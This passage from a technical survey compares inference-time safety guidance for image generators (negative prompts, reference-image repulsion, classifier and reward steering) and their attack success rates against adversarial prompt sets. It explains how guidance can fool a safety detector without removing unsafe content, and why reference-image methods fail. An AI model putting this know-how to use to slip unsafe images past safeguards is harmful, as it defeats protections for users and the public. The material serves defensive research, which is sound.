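Their test on Stable Diffusion 2 was much smaller, with five prompts that tend to produce an object they don't mention. For "English breakfast" the negative prompt was an egg. When they replaced the egg with something unrelated, such as a skyline, DNG's weight fell to zero and the picture stayed almost the same, while guidance of constant strength changed details such as a teacup. That is an advantage for a public service, where most requests are harmless. But they didn't use a detector to check whether the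 eggs had gone, so the experiment provides little evidence about safety.

### Concept Removal Guidance

*Concept Removal Guidance*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, makes two criticisms of the odds. One is that they are unstable when p is close to 1. When p goes from 0.98 to 0.99, the weight rises from 49 to 99, so an error of 0.01 in the estimate roughly doubles the push. This is why DNG has to limit p.

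The other concerns what p means. In CIFAR10, an image that isn't a truck belongs to one of nine other classes, but with free text, "not nudity" covers nearly everything anyone could draw, and there is no single alternative to compare with. The paper argues that the estimate then tends to stay at middling values, which don't help in deciding when to act.

Concept Removal Guidance (CRG) replaces the probability with a score for how much the concept is present. At each step, the score compares two distances:

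‖ε(c) − ε(∅)‖² − ‖ε(c) − ε(h)‖²

The score is high when the prompt's prediction is far from the blank one but close to the harm's. CRG combines the current score, which has a weight of k/2, with a weighted sum over earlier steps. If the total P is no higher than a chosen limit τ, the sampler leaves the prediction alone. Otherwise it makes this correction, where Δ stands for ε(h) − ε(∅):

ε̃ = ε(c) − λ₀·[(P − τ) / (k·‖Δ‖²)]·Δ

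With λ₀ at 1, this is the smallest change that brings P down to the limit. The push grows in proportion to how far P exceeds the limit and doesn't grow out of control as the odds do. In experiments, the method works better with λ₀ above 1, so the tested version makes a larger change than the minimum.

The paper compares the methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using seven terms for nudity as the harm text. The table gives attack success rates (ASR) on three adversarial prompt sets, one of which, P4D, has not appeared earlier in this report. FID measures how much the images generated from 1,000 harmless prompts differ from the unprotected model's.

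| Method | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | MMA-Diffusion | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0.854 | 0.655 | 0.949 | – |
| Constant push | 0.338 | 0.183 | 0.453 | 51.7 |
| DNG | 0.225 | 0.183 | 0.139 | 56.0 |
| CRG | 0.026 | 0.059 | 0.164 | 36.1 |

CRG has a large lead on two of the three sets and changes harmless images least. On MMA-Diffusion, DNG is slightly ahead, or tied with CRG when the generator is Stable Diffusion 3, so the unstable odds seem less damaging than the criticism implies. DNG changed harmless images more than the constant push did, although it was designed to change them less. That fits the criticism that DNG's estimate of p is unreliable with free text.

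In the same comparison, a constant push did far better than SLD on every set, the reverse of SLD's original result. If SLD kept its general list of words, the choice of words could explain much of the difference.

CRG also had the lowest ASR on violence, at 25% to 30% as judged by Q16, against 35% to 40% for DNG and 63% to 76% for the constant push. The best check on the automatic judges is a study of artistic style in which 30 people tried to name the artist each picture imitated. With no safeguard, they recognised Van Gogh in 84% of the images meant to imitate him. This fell to 38% with the constant push, 30% with DNG and 26% with CRG. The methods therefore ranked in the same order as under the automatic judges, but CRG's lead over DNG was small.

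All of this comes from the paper that proposes CRG. According to its limitations section, the method may remain vulnerable to prompts designed to defeat it. CRG still depends on someone choosing the right words for the harm.

### Pushing away from pictures instead of words

Kim and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 1.4 to show Barbie as the face of the world's most famous paintings, and the model imitated Edvard Munch's *The Scream*. The prompt names neither the painter nor the painting, so a safeguard that reads the prompt would not catch the imitation. Their method, the Safe Denoiser, instead steers the image away from a set of reference images. With four versions of *The Scream* as references, the model still showed Barbie but no longer imitated the painting's style.

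The derivation is short. The clean estimate, written E(all) here, averages over both safe and unsafe finished images, so it is a mixture of two averages, E(safe) and E(unsafe), in which the unsafe part has probability p:

E(all) = (1 − p)·E(safe) + p·E(unsafe)

Solving for the safe average gives the estimate that the sampler should use:

E(safe) = E(all) + [p / (1 − p)]·[E(all) − E(unsafe)]

The weight is again the odds of harm, so this method and DNG derive the same rule in different ways. In a two-dimensional example, halving this weight let some samples into the forbidden region, while doubling it kept samples out of both that region and the safe area around it.

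The model supplies E(all). To estimate E(unsafe), the method takes a weighted average of the reference images, favoring those most likely to have produced the current latent after noise was added. Computing the exact odds would require comparing the latent with every safe image in the training data, which contains billions of images. Kim and colleagues instead keep only the part that measures closeness to the unsafe references and multiply it by a tuned constant. The theorem guarantees safe samples for the exact weight, but nobody has shown that the guarantee holds for this approximation.

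For nudity, the method uses 515 reference images and adds about 0.02 seconds to the 3.2 seconds it takes to generate an image. On MMA-Diffusion, it cut the attack success rate from 0.962 to 0.633, close to the 0.601 that SAFREE achieved by editing the text embedding. Combining the two lowered the rate to 0.469, and adding the method to SLD lowered SLD's rate from 0.881 to 0.481, so text-based and image-based methods evidently catch different cases.

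The gains were much smaller on CoPro, the set that covers seven kinds of harm. The average Q16 score fell from 0.170 to 0.151 when the method ran on SLD, and from 0.153 to 0.144 when it ran on SAFREE. In some categories the score rose, for example from 0.144 to 0.161 for illegal activity with SAFREE. A few thousand pictures can cover nudity fairly well, but not illegal activity, which has no typical look.

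The nudity results also need some caution because NudeNet both selected the reference images and scored the output, using the same threshold of 0.6. In practice, a company would have to keep a collection of the images it wants to prevent, which for child abuse material is a crime in most countries.

These figures also help explain SAFREE's puzzling scores on Ring-A-Bell. Kim and colleagues report 0.797 with no safeguard, 0.481 for SLD and 0.278 for SAFREE, and *Decoupled Safety Control* reports the same three numbers. The unusually high 0.278 is therefore probably one measurement that appears in both papers, which makes it look even more like an outlier.

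An earlier method, Sparse Repellency, also uses reference images but draws a sphere of radius r around each one. If the clean estimate x̂₀ falls inside the sphere around a reference xₙ, the method adds (r/‖x̂₀ − xₙ‖ − 1)·(x̂₀ − xₙ), which moves the estimate straight out to the surface. It does nothing outside the spheres. Kim and colleagues compared it with the Safe Denoiser by using each to remove chihuahuas from the output of a model trained on labelled photographs. Both methods removed them completely, and the Safe Denoiser did slightly less damage to the quality and variety of the images.

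Safety-Guided Flow treats both methods as cases of one rule. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how different two sets of samples are, and steers so as to increase the difference between the image and the unsafe references. With a Gaussian kernel k, which is near 1 for similar images and near 0 for different ones, the push is proportional to:

Σₙ k(x̂₀, xₙ)·(x̂₀ − xₙ)

Each reference repels the estimate, and close references repel it much more than distant ones. *Decoupled Safety Control* reports an attack success rate of 0.051 on Ring-A-Bell for Safety-Guided Flow on top of SAFREE, while Kim and colleagues report 0.127 for the Safe Denoiser. On MMA-Diffusion with SLD, the rates are 0.297 and 0.481, respectively. The baselines match, so this comparison is fairer than most.

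*Signed Rectified Flow* (Liao, Su and colleagues, 2026) applies likelihood weighting to flow-matching models. It weights the push by α·r / (1 + α − α·r), where r is the ratio of the density of unwanted images to that of wanted ones and α sets the strength. Like DNG's odds, this weight grows very large as unwanted images start to dominate, and the practical version also needs a cap.

### When the push comes too early

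Ban and colleagues described in 2024 how negative guidance can introduce the concept it names if it starts too early. They also argue, as Koulischer and colleagues report, that a negative prompt is useful only once the ordinary prompt has begun to produce the unwanted feature.

A likely explanation is that a negative prompt changes the latent even when there is nothing to remove. Suppose the negative prompt is "glasses". In the first few steps of a portrait there is no face or glasses yet, so the push away from glasses has nothing to cancel. Instead, it adds a pattern to the latent that is roughly the opposite of glasses and that ordinary noisy portraits don't contain. The network then corrects the latent towards a more typical one, which moves it towards glasses. If the correction overshoots, or continues after the push stops, glasses appear.

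The usual tests could easily miss this. SLD's Max setting has no warm-up, yet it has the lowest score on I2P, probably because most of those prompts were already leading towards something harmful that the guidance could cancel. The effect should show up mainly on harmless prompts, where researchers normally measure only image quality. Anyone who deploys negative guidance should also run a nudity detector on images from harmless prompts, with the safeguard on and off.

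SLD's other settings reduce the risk by starting to steer only after 7 to 15 steps. DNG reduces it by starting from a low probability of harm, which keeps the early steering weak. CRG reduces it by leaving the prediction unchanged until its score passes the limit.

The methods based on reference images, by contrast, act only early. Kim and colleagues found that their push harms the picture in the final steps, because a blend of several hundred reference images is too crude a guide for fine detail. According to the analysis behind Safety-Guided Flow, the push should likewise be strong in an early window and then fade to zero. This is compatible with SLD's later start, since the early push comes from reference images rather than the model's response to a word. A builder who combines the two kinds can use the images to steer the composition while SLD is still warming up, then rely on SLD once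 there is something to remove.

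## Steering with the gradient of a separate classifier

Negative guidance depends on how the generator responds to the words or pictures that represent the harm. A separate classifier adds a second source of information. Developers have already trained detectors for nudity and other harms, and the gradient of such a detector shows which small changes to the partly generated image would make it safer.

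### The safe score from Bayes' rule

The sampler should draw from the images that fit the prompt c and are also safe. Bayes' rule gives their distribution at each noise level:

p(xₜ | c, safe) = p(xₜ | c)·p(safe | xₜ, c) / p(safe | c)

The next step is to take logarithms and then the gradient with respect to xₜ. The denominator doesn't depend on xₜ, so it disappears:

∇log p(xₜ | c, safe) = ∇log p(xₜ | c) + ∇log p(safe | xₜ, c)

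The first term is the ordinary score, which the generator supplies. The second is the safety term, and it points towards changes that make a safe result more likely. The predicted noise is about −bₜ times the score, so the rule for the sampler is:

ε̃ = ε(xₜ, c) − s·bₜ·∇log p(safe | xₜ, c)

Setting s = 1 follows Bayes' rule, and a larger s strengthens the guidance. For samplers that add noise at each step, Dhariwal and Nichol instead shift the mean of the next latent by s·Σ·g, where g is the classifier's gradient and Σ is the variance of the noise in that step. Their derivation assumes that the gradient hardly changes within one step, which is reasonable when the steps are many and small.

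Most detectors report the probability of harm, p, so the probability of safety is 1 − p. It might seem that raising log(1 − p) and lowering log p would come to the same thing. They do give the same direction, but with very different strengths. Write ℓ = log[p/(1 − p)] for the log-odds of harm, the raw score that many classifiers compute before converting it to a probability. Raising log(1 − p) gives a push of −p·∇ℓ, while lowering log p gives −(1 − p)·∇ℓ:

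| Probability of harm p | Weight on −∇ℓ when raising log(1 − p) | Weight on −∇ℓ when lowering log p |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Bayes' rule gives the middle column. The push in the last column is strongest when there is almost nothing to remove, which is the same fault Koulischer and colleagues found in reversed classifier-free guidance (CFG).

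### Three ways to get the gradient

*GradCheck* (Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a classifier trained on clean pictures handles noisy ones, using small pictures of four kinds of sports ball. The classifier was right 99.2% of the time on clean pictures but only 26.65% on noisy ones, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

**Training on noisy images.** Following Dhariwal and Nichol, Vaeth and colleagues trained the same network on noisy images. Its accuracy reached 64.1% on noisy images and stayed above 99% on clean ones. The 64.1% is a good result because the noisiest images have no visible structure. In 2021, Nichol and colleagues retrained CLIP from scratch on noisy images so that it could guide a generator, but Bansal and colleagues point out that this is very expensive. Among safety methods, ASCG uses a classifier trained on noisy images.

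**Using the clean estimate.** A safeguard can avoid the training by applying an ordinary detector to the clean estimate x̂₀. Na and colleagues call the safety version of this Safe Data Guidance (SDG). It relies on an approximation. The exact probability of safety is an average over every finished image that the current latent could still become:

p(safe | xₜ, c) = average of p(safe | x₀)

The clean estimate approximates the average of those images, so SDG computes this instead:

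p(safe | average of x₀)

It replaces the average of the scores with the score of the average image. If half of the possible images show a nude figure and half show a clothed one, the average score should be 0.5. The average image, however, is a blur with few recognisable body parts, and a nudity detector might rate it as almost certainly safe. The safety term would then be close to zero even though the final image could still show nudity.

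Na and colleagues show that the error is at most L·m, where L is the steepest slope of the detector's score and m is the average distance between the possible images and their mean. As the noise falls, the possible images become more alike and m shrinks, so the approximation is worst early in sampling. If the detector is a neural network with very steep slopes, the bound is too large to guarantee much. *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof by Lu and colleagues that this kind of guidance does not approximate the exact safety term.

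Early estimates can still be useful because they recover the overall layout of the picture, as *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (2026) notes. A detector will probably find a nude figure early, since it is part of that layout, but find a hate symbol on a small badge only late in the run.

When guidance on the latent is too weak, Bansal and colleagues also take several gradient steps on the clean estimate to find a change Δ that satisfies the detector. They then subtract (aₜ/bₜ)·Δ from the predicted noise. Each of these steps takes less compute than a gradient step on the latent because it doesn't backpropagate through the denoising network.

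**Moving the text embedding.** The third way also applies a detector to the clean estimate, but uses the gradient to change the prompt's embedding instead of the latent. This is Na and colleagues' own method, Safe Text Embedding Guidance (STG):

c ← c + ρ·∇c g(x̂₀)

Here g is a safety score, ∇c is its gradient with respect to the embedding, and ρ sets the size of the step. For nudity, g is minus the sum of NudeNet's confidence scores for exposed body parts. For violence, g is minus the CLIP score between the image and the text "bleeding, suffering, with a gun, horror".

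At each step in the middle part of the run, STG computes the clean estimate and its safety score. If the unsafe score −g reaches a threshold, STG changes the embedding, and the sampler denoises with the new embedding. The changes accumulate because each one starts from the embedding the previous one produced.

Na and colleagues also work out what this does to the image. For small ρ, changing the embedding is equivalent to adding this safety term to the score:

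∇x [ρ·∇c g · ∇c log p(xₜ | c)]

The dot product compares two directions in embedding space, one that makes the image safer and one that makes the current latent more probable. It is large when the same change to the embedding would do both. STG therefore takes into account how plausible the image is under the generator, whereas SDG relies only on the detector. The result holds only to first order in ρ, and the experiments used values from 0.1 to 15, so it is uncertain how closely the result describes them.

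With both methods set up to remove nudity, SDG worsened FID on ordinary COCO captions from 23.2 to 26.9, while STG improved it to 22.0. The CLIP score fell from 31.96 to 29.97 with SDG and to 31.14 with STG. Both used a threshold of 0.01, so a slight sign of nudity was enough to trigger a change, even for a harmless caption. In a separate test, GPT-4o recognised the artist Kelly McKernan's style in 90% of the unprotected images, 30% with SDG and 10% with STG. That test used only 20 prompts, so the gap between the two methods is about four images.

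Generating four images with STG took 45.4 GB of memory instead of 8.2 GB, because calculating the gradient requires storing the network's intermediate results. Half-precision arithmetic reduced this to 22.8 GB. In full precision, a batch took between 23.9 and 50.8 seconds depending on the settings, compared with 15.8 seconds for the unprotected model and 22.7 seconds for Safe Latent Diffusion.

Anyone copying those settings should be careful, because the cost table may mislabel them. It lists 0.15, 0.40 and 0.80 as thresholds, but the run time rises with these values, and a higher threshold should mean fewer updates and a shorter run. The numbers make more sense as the share of steps at which STG may act.

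### A worked example in two dimensions

Na and colleagues also provide a toy problem that is simple enough to solve exactly. An "image" is a point in the plane. The prompt produces points around (1, 0) with a variance of 1 in each direction, and the probability of safety is highest at (1, 2):

p(x | c) ∝ exp(−½·‖x − (1, 0)‖²)

p(safe | x) ∝ exp(−½·‖x − (1, 2)‖²)

Multiplying the two Gaussians adds their exponents and gives another Gaussian, centred at (1, 1), halfway between the two points, with a variance of 1/2. At that centre, the prompt's gradient points down and the safety term's gradient points up, both with strength 1, so they cancel.

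To steer harder, raise the safety term to a power k, which multiplies its gradient by k. The variance becomes 1/(1 + k), and the centre moves closer to (1, 2):

| Power k | Centre | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no steering) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1 (Bayes' rule) | (1, 1) | 1/2 |
| 3 | (1, 1.5) | 1/4 |
| 9 | (1, 1.8) | 1/10 |

Stronger steering moves the samples towards safety and also makes them more alike. Dhariwal and Nichol found the same trade-off with real images.

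The loss of variety comes from images to which the safety function gives intermediate probabilities. At k = 3, an image with a safety probability of 0.99 keeps a weight of 0.97, but one at 0.5 drops to 0.125. If every image had a probability of 0 or 1, raising it to a power would change nothing. If a safeguard's detector gives middling scores to swimwear and classical sculpture, turning up the safeguard's strength will remove a lot of both.

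The table describes finished samples. A sampler that multiplies the gradient by 3 at every noise level may not reach exactly that distribution, because a scale other than 1 does not in general correspond to a valid probability distribution. Chao and colleagues proved this, according to *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (Kawar, Ganz and Elad, 2022).

The second half of the experiment concerns a classifier that ranks every image correctly but has the wrong shape. Na and colleagues replaced the squared distance with its fourth power:

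g(x) = exp(−½·‖x − (1, 2)‖⁴)

Points nearer to (1, 2) still score higher, so this function would get a perfect score on any test of ranking. But steering uses the slope of the logarithm, which has changed. At the prompt's centre, where most samples start, the distance to (1, 2) is 2 and the slope is 16 instead of 2, so the push is eight times too strong. Nearer the goal, at a distance of 0.5, the slope is 0.25 instead of 0.5, so the push is half as strong as it should be.

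With the correct function, SDG reached the right distribution. With the distorted one, its samples were further from it, while STG did well with both. The toy example favours STG because the embedding is the centre of the prompt's distribution, so changing it moves the samples directly. The effect of an embedding on a real image is much less predictable.

The warning for SDG still applies to real detectors. Developers usually choose a detector for how well it separates safe images from unsafe ones, which depends on how it ranks them. NudeNet's summed confidences are not probabilities. Two detectors with equal accuracy could therefore steer very differently, and the published accuracy figures would not show the difference.

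### Modular Energy Steering

Modular Energy Steering (Tan et al., April 2026) uses a general-purpose model, rather than a purpose-built detector, to check whether the clean estimate contains anything on a written blacklist. The "energy" is a score that is higher for less desirable images.

The score is the log-odds ℓ from the Bayes derivation, and there are two ways to get it. With a vision-language model, the safeguard asks, "Does this image contain revealing nudity or sexual content?" and compares the probabilities of the two possible answers:

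ℓ = log p(Yes) − log p(No)

With CLIP, the safeguard compares the image with a harmful and a harmless list of words. For nudity, the harmful list has 17 terms, such as "Pornography" and "Lustful", and the harmless list has the 100 class names of a standard image collection, such as "apple" and "bed". For each list, the safeguard divides the image's similarity to each term by CLIP's temperature (a fixed constant), takes the exponential, averages over the list and takes the logarithm. The score ℓ is the harmful list's result minus the harmless list's. The exponential gives the closest match the most weight, so one close match to a harmful term is enough to flag the image.

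At each sampling step the algorithm does the following:

1. Combine the predictions with and without the prompt, as in ordinary CFG, and take the normal step to the next latent.
2. Compute a new clean estimate from that latent, reusing the prediction from step 1, and decode it into a picture.
3. Get ℓ from CLIP or the vision-language model and convert it to a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)).
4. If p is 0.5 or less, leave the latent alone.
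5. If p is above 0.5, add some fresh noise to the latent, then subtract 10·p·∇ℓ.

The paper introduces its method with a formula that lowers log p, which weights the gradient badly. Its algorithm instead uses −p·∇ℓ, the term that Bayes' rule prescribes. It multiplies this term by 10 and turns it off when p is below 0.5, so the size of the multiplier on ∇ℓ jumps from 0 to 5 at that threshold.

Reusing the prediction in step 2 also saves computation. As the algorithm is written, the gradient passes back through CLIP or the vision-language model, then through the decoder, but not through the denoising network, which probably explains why the method is fairly fast. An image takes 6.7 seconds with CLIP and 10.3 with the vision-language model, compared with 4.0 for unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4.

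Adding a target, such as a politician who asks for protection, only requires adding a name to the list. Tan and colleagues tested this with CLIP and up to 18 people at once. The length of the list can affect the score, although they say it doesn't. If only one word matches, the average divides its contribution by the number of words on the list. A list ten times as long would lower ℓ by log 10, or 2.3, for the same picture. That could take p from 0.88 to 0.42, which is below the trigger. The version for vision-language models has a different problem, because its question is whether the picture shows a person who is the first target "and" the second. A literal answer to that would always be no.

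A larger model does not reliably steer better. With the vision-language model InternVL2, the 4-billion-parameter version let through more nudity than the 2-billion one on all four sets of adversarial prompts. The smallest version, with 1 billion parameters, kept nudity low, but its FID on harmless captions was 143, against about 75 for the others, so it evidently damaged harmless pictures too. The smallest CLIP model did about as well as the one Tan and colleagues chose.

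These comparisons are rough because the chosen CLIP model's attack success rate on MMA-Diffusion is 0.155 in the main results but 0.063 in the comparison of model sizes, which is meant to use the same setup.

### Gradients that fool the classifier

Tan and colleagues noticed that their method sometimes leaves a fine texture on the images it steers. They suspect the guidance pushes the sampler off its normal path. A more worrying possibility is that some of the texture appears because it lowers the detector's score.

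Ho and Salimans saw this risk when they compared classifier guidance to an adversarial attack. Researchers call an image that fools a classifier in this way an adversarial example, and the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) calls the classifier's term in the guided score the "adversarial gradient".

A classifier can be highly accurate and still have meaningless gradients, because training evaluates only its outputs. Kawar and colleagues cite a proof by Srinivas and Fleuret that a classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily without affecting its accuracy or training loss.

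Vaeth and colleagues' sports balls show what bad gradients do. They used each classifier to guide a generator towards a chosen ball, made 64 images and asked the same classifier whether it recognised the ball:

| Guidance | Classifier trained on noisy pictures | Classifier trained on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 97% | 16% |
| Clean estimate | 81% | 39% |
| Gradient smoothed over steps | 92% | 16% |
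| Clean estimate and smoothing | 78% | 86% |

With plain gradients, the clean-trained classifier's direction at one step was almost unrelated to its direction at the next. Using the clean estimate helped, but results were still poor. Adding ADAM, a standard method that smooths gradients over time, raised recognition to 86%. ADAM without the clean estimate made no difference, so smoothing helps only when the gradients are already informative. Both fixes made the noise-trained classifier perform worse.

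The same classifier guided the images and scored them here, so FID is a useful independent check, although 64 images is a very small sample. With both fixes, FID for the clean-trained classifier fell from 127 to 24, close to the 27 for the noise-trained classifier, so the images did improve.

Shen and colleagues explain why training a classifier on noisy images helps. They prove that if any score between 0 and C, however jagged, is averaged over random noise of size σ, the slope of the averaged score is at most about 0.8·C/σ. A classifier trained on noisy images learns something close to this average, so tiny changes to the image can't move its output very far. An ordinary classifier applied to the clean estimate has no such guarantee, though that doesn't mean it must fail. The limit also loosens as sampling goes on, becoming ten times higher when σ falls from 1 to 0.1.

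Their experiments show this failure. They used ResNet-50, a common classifier trained on clean photographs, to guide a generator towards an "indigo bird". The guidance worked in one run and failed in another, but the classifier's loss fell to a low level in both, so nobody could have told the runs apart by their loss. They also followed each classifier's gradient for 1,000 steps without a generator. The noise-trained classifier produced images that resembled the target bird, while ResNet-50 produced nothing recognisable.

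Strong guidance does not always produce adversarial examples. Dhariwal and Nichol increased their guidance tenfold without getting any, though their classifier was trained on noisy images. The generator also makes such examples less likely, because each denoising step tends to remove patterns that don't belong in a natural picture.

None of these experiments involved harmful content, which may be harder to filter. The sampler has to produce something that looks like a bird when it is guided towards one, but it might get past a nudity detector without removing the nudity, just by adding a bit of texture in the right place.

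### What reduces the problem

The most thorough remedy is a better classifier. Kawar and colleagues trained one on noisy images and attacked it during training. For each image, they searched for a small change that fooled the classifier, stopped as soon as they found one, and trained the classifier to label the changed image correctly. Compared with Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier, which was trained on noisy images without attacks, theirs improved FID only slightly, from 2.97 to 2.85, and reduced variety a little. Across 200 pairs of images, raters chose the new classifier's image in 40% of their answers and the old one's in 32%. Attacks during training therefore seem to fix a little of the problem that noise training leaves.

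Shen and colleagues' remedy needs no training. At each step, they average the gradients over several randomly altered copies of the clean estimate (ten in their demonstration), made by shifting, resizing, recolouring or cutting out parts. Patterns that fool the classifier often depend on exact pixel values, so these changes can disrupt them while leaving a real bird recognisable. With this averaging, ResNet-50's gradients began to show the target's shape and colour.

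They combine it with a step size that adapts to the gradient g, which speeds up the guidance:

xₜ₋₁ ← xₜ₋₁ − η·(‖ε‖ / ‖g‖²)·g

Here η is a constant. Together the two changes raised the CLIP score of text-guided images from 25.9, for the best earlier method, to 27.7. One CLIP model steered the generator and a larger one measured the results, to avoid rewarding images that only fooled the first. A safeguard should not use this step-size rule without a trigger, because the step length is proportional to 1/‖g‖. The gradient is likely to be small for an image that is already safe, so that image could get a very large push.

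Bansal and colleagues repeat each guided step several times, adding noise before each repeat to return the latent to its previous noise level. They had first tried weakening the guidance to remove strange artefacts, but sometimes no strength gave images that were both realistic and on target. Repeating the step gives the generator more chances to repair the picture, but requires running the network again each time. The fresh noise in Modular Energy Steering may help in a similar way, though it evidently doesn't remove all the texture.

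Another option is to check the classifier against the generator. *DocVCE* (2025), which alters images of documents to explain a classifier's decisions, also encountered adversarial examples. Its solution, taken from earlier work by Farid and colleagues, relies on the difference between CFG's two predictions, which also acts as a classifier. The method compares the two classifiers' gradients patch by patch and sets the separate classifier's gradient to zero wherever the angle between them is too large. A nudity safeguard could do the same with NudeNet's gradient and the generator's direction away from the word "nudity". A pattern that fools NudeNet is unlikely to match that direction. However, the safeguard would miss any harm that the generator doesn't associate with the word, and catching such harm is one of the main reasons to use a separate classifier.

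STG may also be less exposed, because it changes the image only through the prompt embedding. The generator has learned to turn embeddings into natural pictures, so it should be hard to produce a precise pattern of pixels that way. This is still possible, because an optimised embedding can be quite unlike that of any real sentence. STG also normally stops changing the embedding before the final steps, when the generator has the least chance to remove such a pattern.

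Shen and colleagues concede that no training-free method completely removes adversarial gradients. Anyone who steers with an off-the-shelf detector should therefore record its score at every step and have people look at the images whose scores fell the most. In those images, the safeguard either worked best or lowered the score without removing the unsafe content, and the score alone can't show which.

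## Steering by reward

Besides supplying a gradient, a safety score can be used to choose between candidate images, search for a better starting point, or train the model. Researchers call such a score a reward, written r(x₀) for a finished image x₀. A higher reward means a better image.

### The target distribution

All of these methods aim, at least roughly, at the same distribution. Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, write it as the model's own distribution reweighted by the exponential of the reward:

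p_target(x₀ | c) = (1/Z)·p(x₀ | c)·exp(λ·r(x₀))

Z makes the probabilities add up to one, and λ sets the strength of the steering. If one image's reward is one point higher than another's, steering with λ = 1 makes the first image about 2.7 times as likely relative to the second as it was before. With λ = 10, the factor is about 22,000. An image that the model could never produce stays impossible, however high its reward.

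Classifier guidance is the case where the reward is the log-probability of safety. If r(x₀) = log p(safe | x₀) and λ = 1, the exponential is just p(safe | x₀), and the formula becomes Bayes' rule. The match also holds partway through sampling. In a paper on simulating rare weather, Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo*, give the ideal reward for a noisy image:

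rₜ(xₜ) = log of the average of exp(r(x₀)) over the finished images that xₜ could become

Putting in the log-probability of safety gives log p(safe | xₜ), and its gradient is the safety term of classifier guidance.

A reward can also be 0 for a safe image and minus infinity for an unsafe one. The target is then the model's usual output with the unsafe images removed, which is arguably the right goal for a safeguard. This reward has no useful gradient, but methods that select among candidates can still use it.

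### Selection among candidates

The simplest kind of selection, best-of-n, generates n images and returns the one with the highest reward. It wastes computation on candidates that looked bad early on. Feynman-Kac steering, which Singhal and colleagues introduced in January 2025 and named after a formula in probability theory, reallocates that computation during the run:

1. Start several candidates from different noise.
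2. Run the ordinary sampler on each of them for a while.
3. Compute each candidate's clean estimate and score it with the reward.
4. Turn the scores into weights, then draw a new set of candidates with those weights as probabilities. Good candidates may be copied several times, and bad ones tend to disappear.
5. Continue sampling. Fresh noise makes the copies drift apart.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 a few times, then return the finished image with the highest reward.

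Suppose four candidates have rewards of 0, −1, −2 and −3 at the first resampling, and λ = 1:

| Reward | Exponential | Weight | Average copies in the new set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 2.6 |
| −1 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.9 |
| −2 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.3 |
| −3 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.1 |

The worst candidate gets no copies about 88% of the time. Singhal and colleagues used λ = 10 for images. That would give the best of these four candidates a weight above 0.9999, so its copies would almost certainly fill all four places.

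The weights from all the resamplings must multiply to exp(λ·r(x₀)), or the method targets a different distribution. One way to ensure this is to weight by the change in reward since the last resampling, so that the intermediate rewards cancel. The image experiments instead used the highest reward so far and corrected for it at the end. This made images match their prompts better but could reduce variety.

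On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Feynman-Kac steering with four candidates raised the GenEval score from 0.45 to 0.55. GenEval tests whether images contain the objects, counts and colours a prompt asks for. Best-of-four reached 0.52, so most of the gain came from generating four candidates instead of one. Feynman-Kac steering took 8.1 seconds, while guidance with the reward's gradient took 20 seconds and barely improved on the unsteered model.

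### When safe candidates are rare

Selection can only return what the model produces. If 5% of the outputs for a prompt are safe, the probability that four independent candidates are all unsafe is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. A 95% chance of at least one safe image requires 59 candidates. Subedi and colleagues note that the number required grows in proportion to one over the probability that an output is safe.

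Resampling can do better than this if the early scores are informative. Singhal and colleagues used it to look for toxic output from a text diffusion model. With eight candidates, it raised the share of toxic outputs from 0.3% to 64.7%, whereas eight independent samples would include a toxic one about 2% of the time. But if every candidate for a prompt is developing into the same nude figure, the weights will be nearly equal and resampling will change little.

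Singhal and colleagues did not test image safety. Their image rewards covered human preference and the class of object shown. Peng, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguarding Text-to-Image Generation via Inference-Time Prompt-Noise Optimization*, did test best-of-n on safety, as a baseline for their own method. They used 331 of the hardest prompts in Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), with Q16 as the judge:

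| Images per prompt | Flagged, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Flagged, with Safe Latent Diffusion | Time, Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 42% | 2.5 s |
| 10 | 43% | 9% | 25 s |
| 20 | 35% | 5% | 50 s |
| 40 | 23% | 3% | 105 s |

If all the prompts were equally risky, selecting from ten images would reduce the unsafe rate from 73% to about 4%. It only falls to 43%, so for many prompts nearly every image must be unsafe by this measure. Selecting from ten images made with Safe Latent Diffusion does better than selecting from forty made without it, and takes a quarter of the time. Selection therefore works much better when added to steering than when used instead of it.

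There is less evidence on Feynman-Kac steering. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Specificity-Aware Diffusion Steering via Variance-Reduced Sequential Monte Carlo*, used it to suppress harmless concepts on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with the five prompts from Koulischer and colleagues' test. When the unwanted concept was related to the prompt, steering suppressed it less than a plain negative prompt did, with a CLIP similarity to the concept of 0.176 against 0.147. The steered images matched the wanted prompt better, at 0.270 against 0.248. Wang and colleagues' own version, which also adjusts how each candidate moves between resamplings, did better than both methods on both measures, at 0.141 and 0.272. *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* applies a related approach to nudity and uses NudeNet to evaluate the results on five adversarial prompt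 sets.

Repeated resampling can also leave candidates that all descend from only a few distinct ancestors (*VASR*, 2026). In a safeguard, one early mistake by the detector can therefore spread to every remaining candidate.

A detector's misses matter more when safe images are rare. For the prompt with 5% safe outputs, if a detector passes every safe image and only 5% of unsafe ones, about 49% of the images it passes will be unsafe. Generating more candidates makes it more likely that at least one passes, but doesn't lower that percentage.

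### Optimising the prompt and the noise

When no candidate is safe, a safeguard can search for a better one. Prompt-Noise Optimization (PNO), from Peng and colleagues, treats the prompt embedding and all the random noise used in a run as adjustable. It works on one request at a time and leaves the model's weights alone:

1. Generate a complete image and have Q16 estimate the probability f that it is safe.
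2. Compute the loss 5 − 5f. If it is below 2.5, meaning that f is above 0.5, return the image.
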